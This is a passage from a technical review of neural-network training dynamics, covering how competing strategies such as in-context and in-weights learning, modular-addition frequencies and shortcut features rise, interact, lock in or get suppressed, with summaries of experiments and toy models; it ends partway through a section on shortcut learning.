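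A rival explanation predicts the same rise and fall without a choice between separate strategies. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) write the memorising predictor for linear regression as a sum of increasingly complex terms. The simplest uses only the average training task. The next important term multiplies each y in the input by its x, adds up the results and applies the sum to the new x, which comes close to ridge regression when there are many examples. The remaining terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the prediction towards the nearest task. A learner that picks up the simple terms first will therefore pass through something like ridge regression before it memorises.

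Turnbull and Simon showed this in kernel machines and in networks deep in the lazy regime. Both use fixed features, so they cannot build new circuits that might compete. The lazy networks still generalised first and began to memorise later.

The researchers then tested the idea in 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. They drew one set of tasks at random as usual. In the other sets, they reduced or removed the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Networks trained on the reduced-kurtosis tasks generalised for longer before they began to memorise, and those trained on tasks with the kurtosis removed kept generalising throughout training.

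The compression estimate does little to explain such a large delay, because a table of 256 tasks takes up about as much space whether or not its kurtosis is zero. Turnbull and Simon also report that the ideal memorising predictors for the different sets differed too little to explain the delay. The local learning coefficient might differ between these networks, but the experiment did not measure it.

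The result challenges the picture of two separate strategies with a shifting balance between them. It is easier to reconcile with the broader idea that training moves from simple to complex solutions as the evidence grows. In linear regression, generalising may be an unfinished form of memorising. However, Turnbull and Simon studied only that task, and Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for generalising and memorising in the Markov chain networks.

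Even those circuits overlap, because the first layer attends to the previous state in both. A network that has built one therefore already has part of the other, but the log-odds formula calculates each strategy's complexity as if the network had to build it from scratch.

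## Strategies that share parts can help each other form

When two strategies share part of a network, training one also builds part of the other. In the interaction account, this help can determine whether a strategy forms at all, including one the network later abandons. The main evidence comes from in-context learning that appears during training and then fades.

### In-context learning that fades

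Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a transformer can lose in-context learning while its training loss is still falling. Researchers had assumed that it would persist. The team trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input showed eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as the one to be labelled, so the network could either copy the label from the input or remember it from training. In-context learning rose, peaked and then declined. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new experiments ran for 50 million.

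The researchers suspected that the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more room, did lose in-context learning more slowly. But width might simply improve in-context learning, so the researchers also trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. In those tests, extra width consistently helped networks store labels but did not consistently improve in-context learning, so reduced competition is the likelier explanation for the slower loss.

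In-context learning did not decline during training when the researchers penalised large weights, which suggests that it needs smaller weights than memorising does. These results did not explain why the network first learned a strategy that it later lost.

### A second layer that serves both strategies

Singh and colleagues studied this question in 2025 using a transformer small enough to examine in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They trained it on 12,800 classes of characters, with 20 drawings of each. In the conflict test, which swaps the two labels in the input, the network mostly followed the swapped labels early in training. After the long period of coexistence, it followed its stored pairings almost every time.

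The final network still depended on the labels in its input, however. If the correct label appeared in the input beside the wrong character, the network produced it rather than the other label 98.7% of the time. If the correct label was missing, the network almost never produced it, even after much longer training. This strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

Suppose the input shows the character K with the label 24 and M with the label 25, and the network has to label another drawing of K. In ICL, previous-token heads in the first layer pass information about each character to the label after it, and induction heads in the second layer find the label that follows K and copy it, giving 24. In CIWL, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into a typical example of its class, though they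 could not confirm this directly. As in ICL, the second layer then compares the new drawing with the label positions and copies the label that matches. If the conflict test swaps the labels, ICL gives 25 and CIWL still gives 24.

To check that the first layer was responsible for the switch, the researchers took the second layer from the end of training and put it into networks from earlier in the same run. Except at the very beginning of training, these networks behaved much as they had before the swap. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at a chosen point, later changes in the second layer made very little difference to the network's behaviour.

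### How CIWL helps ICL and then blocks it

Singh and colleagues tested whether ICL forms faster without a rival by changing the labels from one input to the next, so that stored pairings were useless and only ICL could work. The network got stuck at a high loss and learned very slowly, whereas ICL should have formed faster if the strategies only competed. When the researchers gave the network the second layer and output weights of a network that had ended up with CIWL, and kept these weights fixed, ICL formed quickly.

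The donor network had used ICL earlier in training, so its second layer might have retained something from that period. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve, and used second layers from different points in that run. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences allowed ICL to form. Earlier and later layers did not, the later ones probably because they had become too specialised.

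The researchers also took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, which either strategy can solve. Networks from early in the run developed ICL and then lost it, while those in which CIWL had fully formed never developed it.

CIWL therefore helps ICL form while it is half-formed itself, but blocks ICL once it is fully formed. CIWL doesn't need similar help from ICL. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly the usual schedule. The circuits in Gibson and colleagues' gated mixture cannot help each other this way, because they have separate weights and a growing circuit only takes gradient away from its rivals.

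### A toy model with shared vectors

Singh and colleagues condensed these interactions into a toy model in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors, a, b, c and d, to reduce

loss = (L₁ + μ)·L₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

where

L₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

L₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the next, and an asterisk marks a vector's target. L₁ is the error of ICL, which needs a, b and c, and L₂ is the error of CIWL, which needs d, b and c. The vectors a and d represent the two roles of the first layer, while b and c represent the second layer. Because both strategies need b and c, any progress one makes on them also helps the other.

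The model multiplies the two errors because either strategy can solve the task without the other. The constant μ gives CIWL a long-run advantage because a loss of μL₂ remains even when ICL is perfect and L₁ is zero, and only CIWL can remove it. The last term, with strength α, adds a penalty when a and d are both large, since a first-layer head cannot fully attend to two places at the same time.

For illustration, the table replaces each vector with a single number whose target is 1, keeps b and c at 1, and sets α to 0.1. The loss is then ((1 − a)² + μ)(1 − d)² + 0.1a²d².

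| Stage | a (ICL) | d (CIWL) | Loss if μ = 0.1 | Loss if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A mixture | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| CIWL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations, a had 20 entries and d had 160. The model averages the errors over all entries, so each entry of the longer vector gets a smaller push, and ICL forms first. As L₁ shrinks, the push on d weakens too, but μ keeps it from reaching zero. As d slowly grows, L₂ falls, which weakens the push that keeps a near its target. The penalty on a also rises, so a eventually falls back to zero and ICL disappears. With μ = 0, the loss is zero once ICL is complete, so CIWL doesn't develop further and ICL stays.

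### Making in-context learning last

According to the toy model, ICL should persist if it forms first and can fit the data as well as CIWL. In the ordinary data, the labelled character and the new one are different drawings from the same class, so ICL has to match two drawings that vary, while CIWL matches one drawing to a fixed label. The researchers removed this disadvantage by making the two drawings identical, and ICL stayed dominant throughout training. ICL also showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer setup from 2023, although the comparison run in that setup had lost only part of its ICL by the end.

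This simple model led to a successful way of controlling a larger network, which is impressive. But the result is consistent with both the interaction account and the Bayesian explanation of transience, which also implies that a more complex strategy won't take over unless it fits better. The experiments with transplanted layers are stronger evidence of interaction because they show that one strategy's weights speed up the other.

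The rise and fall of ICL in the toy model is weaker evidence, because the researchers built in the sharing, the competition and the long-run advantage, and chose a slower vector for CIWL. They did not plan for CIWL's error to rise briefly when ICL was almost complete, but it did, and they then found a similar bump in the real transformer's loss. They do not fully understand why this happens.

The model also conflicts with one of the experiments. Its vectors b and c have the same targets for both strategies, so fully trained CIWL should leave them ideal for ICL. But in the CIWL-only run, the fully trained second layer no longer supported ICL. The two strategies' requirements for that layer evidently overlap only partly.

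The cycle also depends on the architecture. With two other common ways of encoding token positions, ICL did not emerge in the two-layer network. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers and used only five drawings per class, ICL faded and later returned.

### Circles that compete and combine

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied a case with many more competitors. Their networks learned to add modulo 59. A network can do this by arranging the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. There are 29 different circles, and the one with frequency k places the number t at the angle 2πkt/59. All of them are faintly present in the random starting weights, but usually only three to five survive training.

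Circles with a stronger initial signal, meaning a larger share of the starting weights, survived more often. The correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85, based on ten sets of starting values for the numbers' representations, with 50 runs each. The researchers then strengthened or weakened one circle before training. It nearly always survived when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when its signal was far below.

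Circles that grew faster, or shrank less, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used early growth and initial signal identified survivors with 83.8% accuracy. Unless the test used equal numbers of survivors and losers, this is little or no better than predicting that every circle dies, which would be right 83–90% of the time.

Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species competing for limited resources. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions to represent each number with, and fewer survived under stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all of them survived and the network failed to generalise.

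The surviving circles also worked together. When the researchers removed all but one, the network could not solve the task. Keeping two still left a considerable loss, and keeping three brought it close to zero. In principle one circle is enough, but none of their networks settled on one. A network that started with a single circle revived others and ended up with four. Two were enough if they were the two that had become strongest in an earlier run from the same starting representations. The usual need for three therefore comes from how these networks solve the task, not from the task itself.

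### Do the ecological equations explain anything?

To describe how the circles affect one another, Ding and colleagues began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. A version with a term for every pair of circles needs more than 13,000 coefficients for 29 circles. It fitted the growth rates almost perfectly but became unstable when the researchers used it to trace a whole trajectory. A simpler linear version worked better:

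dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i, and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on its growth. If A₁₂ is −0.02 and circle 2 has a signal of 5, circle 2 lowers the growth rate of circle 1 by 0.1. If Aᵢⱼ is positive, circle j helps circle i grow. Some fitted coefficients were positive and others were negative. The equations still followed the training curves reasonably well when the fitting method set most coefficients to zero.

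The linear version is closer to a description than an explanation. It has 870 adjustable numbers, and the researchers judged it by how well it reproduced the curves they had fitted it to. They used only the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, because weight decay dominates after that. A positive coefficient may mean only that two circles grew at the same time. A better test would be to strengthen one circle partway through training and see whether its supposed partners grow faster.

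He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive the competition from gradient descent instead of fitting a model to it. Each hidden neuron in their two-layer network starts with a mixture of frequencies and ends with one. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that the winner is the frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. This gives a reason for Ding and colleagues' finding that a strong start matters.

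But the competition in this proof takes place within each neuron, and the network as a whole kept all 11 of its possible frequencies. The neurons also work together, since each one's output is noisy and combining many outputs cancels the noise, much as a majority vote would. This improves the network's output, but unlike the sharing between ICL and CIWL, it doesn't show that one strategy helps another to form.

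### Shared parts in larger models

Larger language models reuse components across tasks, but there is much less evidence that this reuse helps strategies form. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components shared by all six, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. But two tasks can use different neurons within the same block, and circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

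A single attention head can also support answers from both stored knowledge and the input. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, disabled heads in Gemma-2b while the input contradicted a fact the model had learned. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the input's answer when the contradiction was a single sentence. For two of the four, removal lowered that probability when the contradiction was a coherent passage. This shows that a trained model can have shared parts, but it doesn't show how they developed.

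Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked attention heads during the training of seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Many function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by examples in the input, started as induction heads. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help the more abstract mechanism form, but their evidence is correlational, and they also consider that these heads might perform both functions.

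Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by suppressing copying from the start. They trained a billion-parameter model and ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the training text. The model ended up 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect in the first 5,000 steps.

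The model still learned to infer tasks from examples, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training as the normal model. Across 34 tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples, it averaged 22.1% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. It also formed function-vector heads. This model therefore didn't need strong copying to develop the ability, though the little copying that remained may have helped.

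## Whether an early lead lasts and the loser disappears

The accounts of competition differ on what happens after one strategy takes the lead. If training simply continues, then under the speed account, the leader can stay ahead permanently. The efficiency account predicts that, under weight decay, the strategy needing smaller weights eventually takes over, and the evidence account predicts that the better-fitting one does.

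The accounts also differ on restarts and new data. Under the efficiency and evidence accounts, a second network trained from another seed may switch earlier or later than the first, but both should end up with the same strategy. Under the speed account, chance events early in training can settle the outcome permanently, a form of path dependence. If the training data change, the efficiency and evidence accounts predict that the network will adopt whichever strategy suits the new data, as in ungrokking, whereas under the speed account the earlier data can have a lasting effect. The interaction account makes no general prediction about the winner, but it implies that a losing strategy can survive in the parts it shares with the winner.

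### One hundred copies of BERT

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a narrower task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new output layer. On ordinary test sentences, the networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

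A network can do well on this task with a shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" share every word, but neither follows from the other, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On conflict pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each of these networks made only three passes through the data, so part of the spread may be due to timing. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found that BERT's accuracy on such pairs starts to rise long after its ordinary accuracy has levelled off, and it reached 87% in their network. The late rise was much smaller when the task was to recognise paraphrased questions, where the network ended at 15% accuracy on pairs that share their words but differ in meaning.

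Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether networks with different strategies also lie in different regions of weight space. They took two fine-tuned networks with weights θ_A and θ_B and measured the loss along the straight line between them:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

with α running from 0 to 1. When both networks used the shortcut, or neither did, the loss stayed low along the line. Between a network that used it and one that didn't, the loss rose in the middle.

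Two networks can have a barrier of this kind between them even if they use the same strategy. For example, a network whose output is w₁ × w₂ × input gives the same answers with both weights at 1 as with both at −1, but halfway between, both weights are 0 and so is the output. The result is still informative because the barriers lined up with behaviour on conflict tests. However, it concerns only straight lines, and a curved path might avoid the barrier.

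Juneja and colleagues also followed their paraphrase networks through longer fine-tuning. Shortcut networks near the boundary between the two groups drifted towards the better-generalising group, while those in the middle of the shortcut group moved further into it. This is evidence for lock-in, at least over the length of a fine-tuning run.

### Two peaks across seeds

A cleaner test needs two rules that both fit the training data perfectly. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into yes/no questions. The correct English rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules produce the correct question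 for every such example in the training data.

The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does. None of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule when no statements had such a clause, but most did when all of them had one. When only some statements had one, every run that settled ended at about 0% or 100% on the conflict test, and the rest kept oscillating.

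To measure the oscillation, Qin and colleagues averaged the absolute change in conflict accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Over 300,000 steps, this average is about 0.7 points for a run that climbs once from 0% to 100%, and 40 points for a run that alternates between 30% and 70% at successive checkpoints.

None of the accounts directly predicts oscillation, which is neither lock-in nor convergence. It appeared mainly where the data did not clearly favour either strategy. When the statements with a clause in the middle had fewer than five distinct sentence structures, the networks memorised them. With 5 to 20 structures the networks were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the correct rule. This pattern fits the evidence account, because more varied data make memorising harder, and chance should matter most when the data support both strategies about equally.

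In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same task from 80 random seeds, for twice as many steps. With 90% of the copied statements favouring the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the conflict test, but some still scored 0%. The results still formed two peaks when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. Three-layer networks' scores formed a single peak around 70%, apparently because the networks were too small to learn either rule properly.

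Zhao and colleagues found two peaks in other tasks too. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs divided into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose gradually as the networks grew. They also reset the last attention layer and output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to new random weights and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs almost never produced a valid answer, while others scored at or above chance. A model three times as large had no failing group.

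On the addition and multiple-choice tasks, some networks have an ability that others lack, so longer training might close the gap. Question formation is the better test of lock-in because both groups of networks have a working rule. The split there remained after twice as much training, which favours the speed account. But both teams lowered the learning rate during training, which makes a late switch between rules harder. The efficiency account also makes no prediction for this task until someone measures which rule needs smaller weights.

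Weight decay makes outcomes more uniform. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. The networks could either count the opening and closing brackets or check that they nest properly, and the two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(". With weight decay, the networks' answers to such strings became more consistent, but the favoured rule depended on depth. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting. This fits the efficiency account if the more efficient strategy depends on the architecture, but it rules out a single ranking of strategies from simple to complex.

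### Longer training is not always enough

Training a network for longer does not necessarily erase the effects of its starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers whose random starting weights ranged from very small to large. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, all of them fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap essentially unchanged.

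Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the gap only slightly, to 23.8 points. Adding weight decay as well reduced it to 0.3 points. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced it to 4.3 points even at the low learning rate and without weight decay.

Das and colleagues propose measuring training by the accumulated strength of the processes that erase the starting point. For weight decay of strength λ, this is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 count for as much as 10,000 steps at 0.001. For the randomness from small batches, it is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 count for as much as 100,000 steps at 0.001.

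This may explain why there is evidence for both lock-in and convergence. A network trained with small steps and no weight decay can keep traces of its start indefinitely, while the same network loses them under strong weight decay. However, the experiment compared accuracies and did not identify the strategies behind them.

The order of the training data can also have a lasting effect on a network's internal representations. In Mutlu (2026), *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, five pairs of identical networks learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, then trained on all ten digits for 50,000 steps without weight decay. Their accuracies ended only 0.18 points apart on average. A score for the difference between their representations, where 0 means no difference, rose from 0.153 after 10,000 of these steps to 0.190 at the end. But a new output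 layer trained on 500 examples of each digit did nearly equally well with either network's representations. These results don't show that the networks used different strategies.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports path dependence in preference training, where a language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained for 200 steps at a high value of a setting called β and then 200 steps at a low value did worse at logic than models trained only for 200 steps at the low value. The first group also trained for twice as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting at a high β.

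### Three fates of a losing strategy

A strategy that no longer decides the output may have lost its circuit altogether. The circuit may also be intact but outvoted, or the winning strategy may be using its parts. Conflict tests cannot tell these cases apart, but other tests can:

| Test | Circuit erased | Circuit outvoted | Parts reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new output layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged | Close to guessing | Old strategy works again | Shared features are available |
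| Retrain the old behaviour | No faster than in a new network | Much faster | Faster if the shared parts are slow to learn |
| Disable the old circuit | Little change | Winner does as well or better | Winner fails |

A network may also fail the first two tests because its circuit never formed. Only checking for the circuit earlier in training can rule that out.

### Outvoted features

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied a real version of the bird classifier. Their pictures place photographed birds on separate photographs of water or land, and the background is misleading in only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. The network's accuracy was 74.9% on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set in which all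 four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to 92.9%.

A new last layer probably draws on a strategy the network was already using, rather than assembling a new one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose background always matched the type of bird, and its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 38%. When they placed the birds on a plain grey background, the same network, with no retraining, classified at least 94% of each type correctly. They also found that the scores for a whole picture were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird features were therefore already contributing to the answer, but the background outweighed them.

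These networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs, so they may have had good bird features from the start. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% when the halves conflicted. A new output layer could still recover the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse with cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of training images, a new output layer could recover the cars and trucks too.

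Gradient starvation predicts the result for cars and trucks, but the other cases show that a strategy can stop determining the output and still develop. Retraining the last layer is not a complete remedy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that the retrained networks could still depend on misleading features.

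A losing strategy can also determine a network's output again on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the one-layer bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay classified ordinary strings almost perfectly, but judged the conflict strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule fails on half of the unbalanced training strings, so the networks could not have been relying on it for the training data. Other one-layer networks went through a similar phase early in training and then left it. The researchers suspect that the rule is a leftover circuit that training suppressed only on the kinds of string in the training data. No one-layer network trained with weight decay behaved this way.

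### A shortcut inside the better solution

Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing an overridden shortcut from BERT harmed the rival strategy instead of helping it. They searched for small sets of components that could reproduce the fine-tuned network's ordinary performance, using 12 seeds at each of two sizes. Nine attention heads appeared in every set, including the sets that failed the conflict tests almost completely. The same nine were already present just before the network began to generalise. Four of them attended to words that occurred in both sentences, the information the shortcut uses.

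Disabling three of the nine heads lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.3% to 80.4%, but it lowered accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped from 86.7% to 3.6%. The better strategy evidently depends on information about which words the sentences share, and later heads combine that information with other cues.

The number of components needed to match the network's performance on conflict pairs also rose as the network generalised. If a compact solution had replaced a larger one, as in some accounts of grokking, that number should have fallen. This rise strongly supports the interaction account, although the evidence for shared parts comes from fairly small language models. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that much larger models may generalise differently.

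### Suppressed abilities that return

Fine-tuning often seems to remove an ability that later comes back. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes language models that were trained on repeated mathematics solutions and seemed to lose their mathematical skill in later training. Training them only on the format of answers restored their performance. Since this format training did not teach mathematics, the skill must have survived the earlier training that seemed to remove it.

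*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it from producing a memorised secret, but one to three steps of training on the secret brought it back. This quick recovery means little without knowing how fast a model that had never seen the secret would learn it. A simple classifier could still detect the secret perfectly from the edited model's internal activity, which is better evidence that the secret had survived.

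Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a suppressed circuit lasts. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that omitted three of the six. The omitted expansions soon fell from half of what the networks generated to almost none. But when an omitted expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the networks still interpreted it correctly, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

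The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a third made suppression take three times as many steps, but made the loss of the underlying representations take nine times as many. Steps in a consistent direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of that number. Luo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights.

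To check this, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued competition from the winner was not the cause. Weight decay of strength λ could destroy them sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps with a learning rate η of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Penalising the weights for moving away from their values before fine-tuning could preserve the representations throughout, without bringing back the old behaviour.

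A retraining test on a single seed confirmed the difference between suppression and erasure. Before the representations decayed, a network relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After they decayed, most of this advantage was gone. Relearning time had already begun to rise while the representations were intact, because deeper suppression takes longer to undo, so slow relearning alone does not prove that a circuit is gone.

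Luo and colleagues saw the same sequence in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but it could still recover the language immediately until about step 100. After that, recovery became much slower.

These results limit what the speed account can explain. A lack of gradient can stop a circuit from growing, but it does not remove one that has already formed. Weight decay or drift has to do that, and until then a change in the data can bring the circuit back. It may not come back if the winning strategy has reshaped the parts both strategies need, as shown by ICL's failure to return after CIWL has fully formed.

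### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers could test lock-in directly on question formation by training several hundred seeds on a mixture of data that leads some to learn one rule and some the other. In half the runs, they would slow the learning of the correct rule's circuit early on by reducing its gradient, as Gibson and colleagues did with the induction head, and then let it learn at its normal rate. They would keep training all the networks at a constant learning rate, some with weight decay and some without, for much longer than the existing studies did.

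Suppose 70% of the ordinary networks and 30% of the slowed ones use the correct rule early in training. Under lock-in, those shares would stay about the same. Under convergence, both groups would move towards the same rule, but the slowed networks would take longer. The seed split that Gibson and colleagues found near 94 Markov chains is a partial test of this, but it lasted only 50,000 steps. Das and colleagues' results suggest that weight decay may make lock-in less likely and convergence more likely.

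The hardest step would be finding the right circuit to slow. In the bracket networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked nesting and reliably predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. But when they disabled these heads, they found that some had been working against that rule.

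## When a shortcut beats the intended rule

A shortcut could win because it predicts the label well, because the network can extract it easily, or because it needs only small weights. These advantages tend to occur together in ordinary data, so researchers build artificial data in which they can change one and keep the others fixed.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of training cases in which the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In the paper, a shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature, the one the network is supposed to use.

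Each example in the researchers' artificial data contained two hidden numbers, one per feature, and the sign of each number pointed to a label. The researchers set predictivity by moving the averages of the two classes closer together or further apart, and availability mainly by multiplying a feature by a constant before mixing it into the input. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

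When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the gap in availability was large enough, they relied more on the available feature even when it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew with the depth of the network. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

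For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's strength trades off against its predictivity. Let a be the strength of a feature and μ the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both features. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs to be only about 1.24 times as strong for the ReLU network to favor it. The result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and it depends on several approximations.

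The researchers found the same bias in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when the features were the colours of a large circle and a small square. They then used photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would, so they inferred that the background was more available. That inference is circular on its own, since availability is supposed to explain the reliance. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on conflict pictures, which is independent evidence that the background was more available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also finds that shortcuts in real data are less predictive and more available.

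Availability depends on the network as well as the data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the feature more complex and less available, while randomly flipped labels make it less predictive. Transformers did better on noisy features than on complex ones, even when the complex ones were highly predictive. Plain networks without attention showed the opposite pattern. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

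### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported that neural networks have an extreme preference for simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so a slab with five bands needs four pieces.

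When one linear feature and many slab features all predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the linear one. Shuffling the slab features between examples did not change the output, even when there were 249 of them. Four standard image networks showed the same pattern on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. They ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

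In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the correct label in only 95% of cases, while each slab feature did so in all of them. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% accuracy on new cases. Networks trained with the linear feature as well reached only about 95%, and shuffling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

Later work suggests that the preference is less absolute than this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the images of digits and vehicles. Using a spectral analysis that treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, it finds networks that respond to the photograph. This fits the earlier evidence from last-layer retraining that a network can contain a feature that doesn't affect its output.

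### How much loss is left for the rule

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 cases, each with one of two labels. A shortcut gives the right answer in 950 of them. The intended rule is right in all 1,000 but takes longer to learn. If the network uses only the shortcut, it minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 95%.

The push towards the rule is one minus the probability of the correct label, averaged over all cases. The table shows it relative to a starting value of 100.

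| State of the network | Average loss | Push towards the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 50% on each label | 0.693 | 100 |
| Shortcut in place, 50 exceptions wrong | 0.199 | 19 |
| Shortcut in place, exceptions memorised, 99% on every correct label | 0.010 | 2 |
| Perfect shortcut, 99.9% on every correct label | 0.001 | 0.2 |

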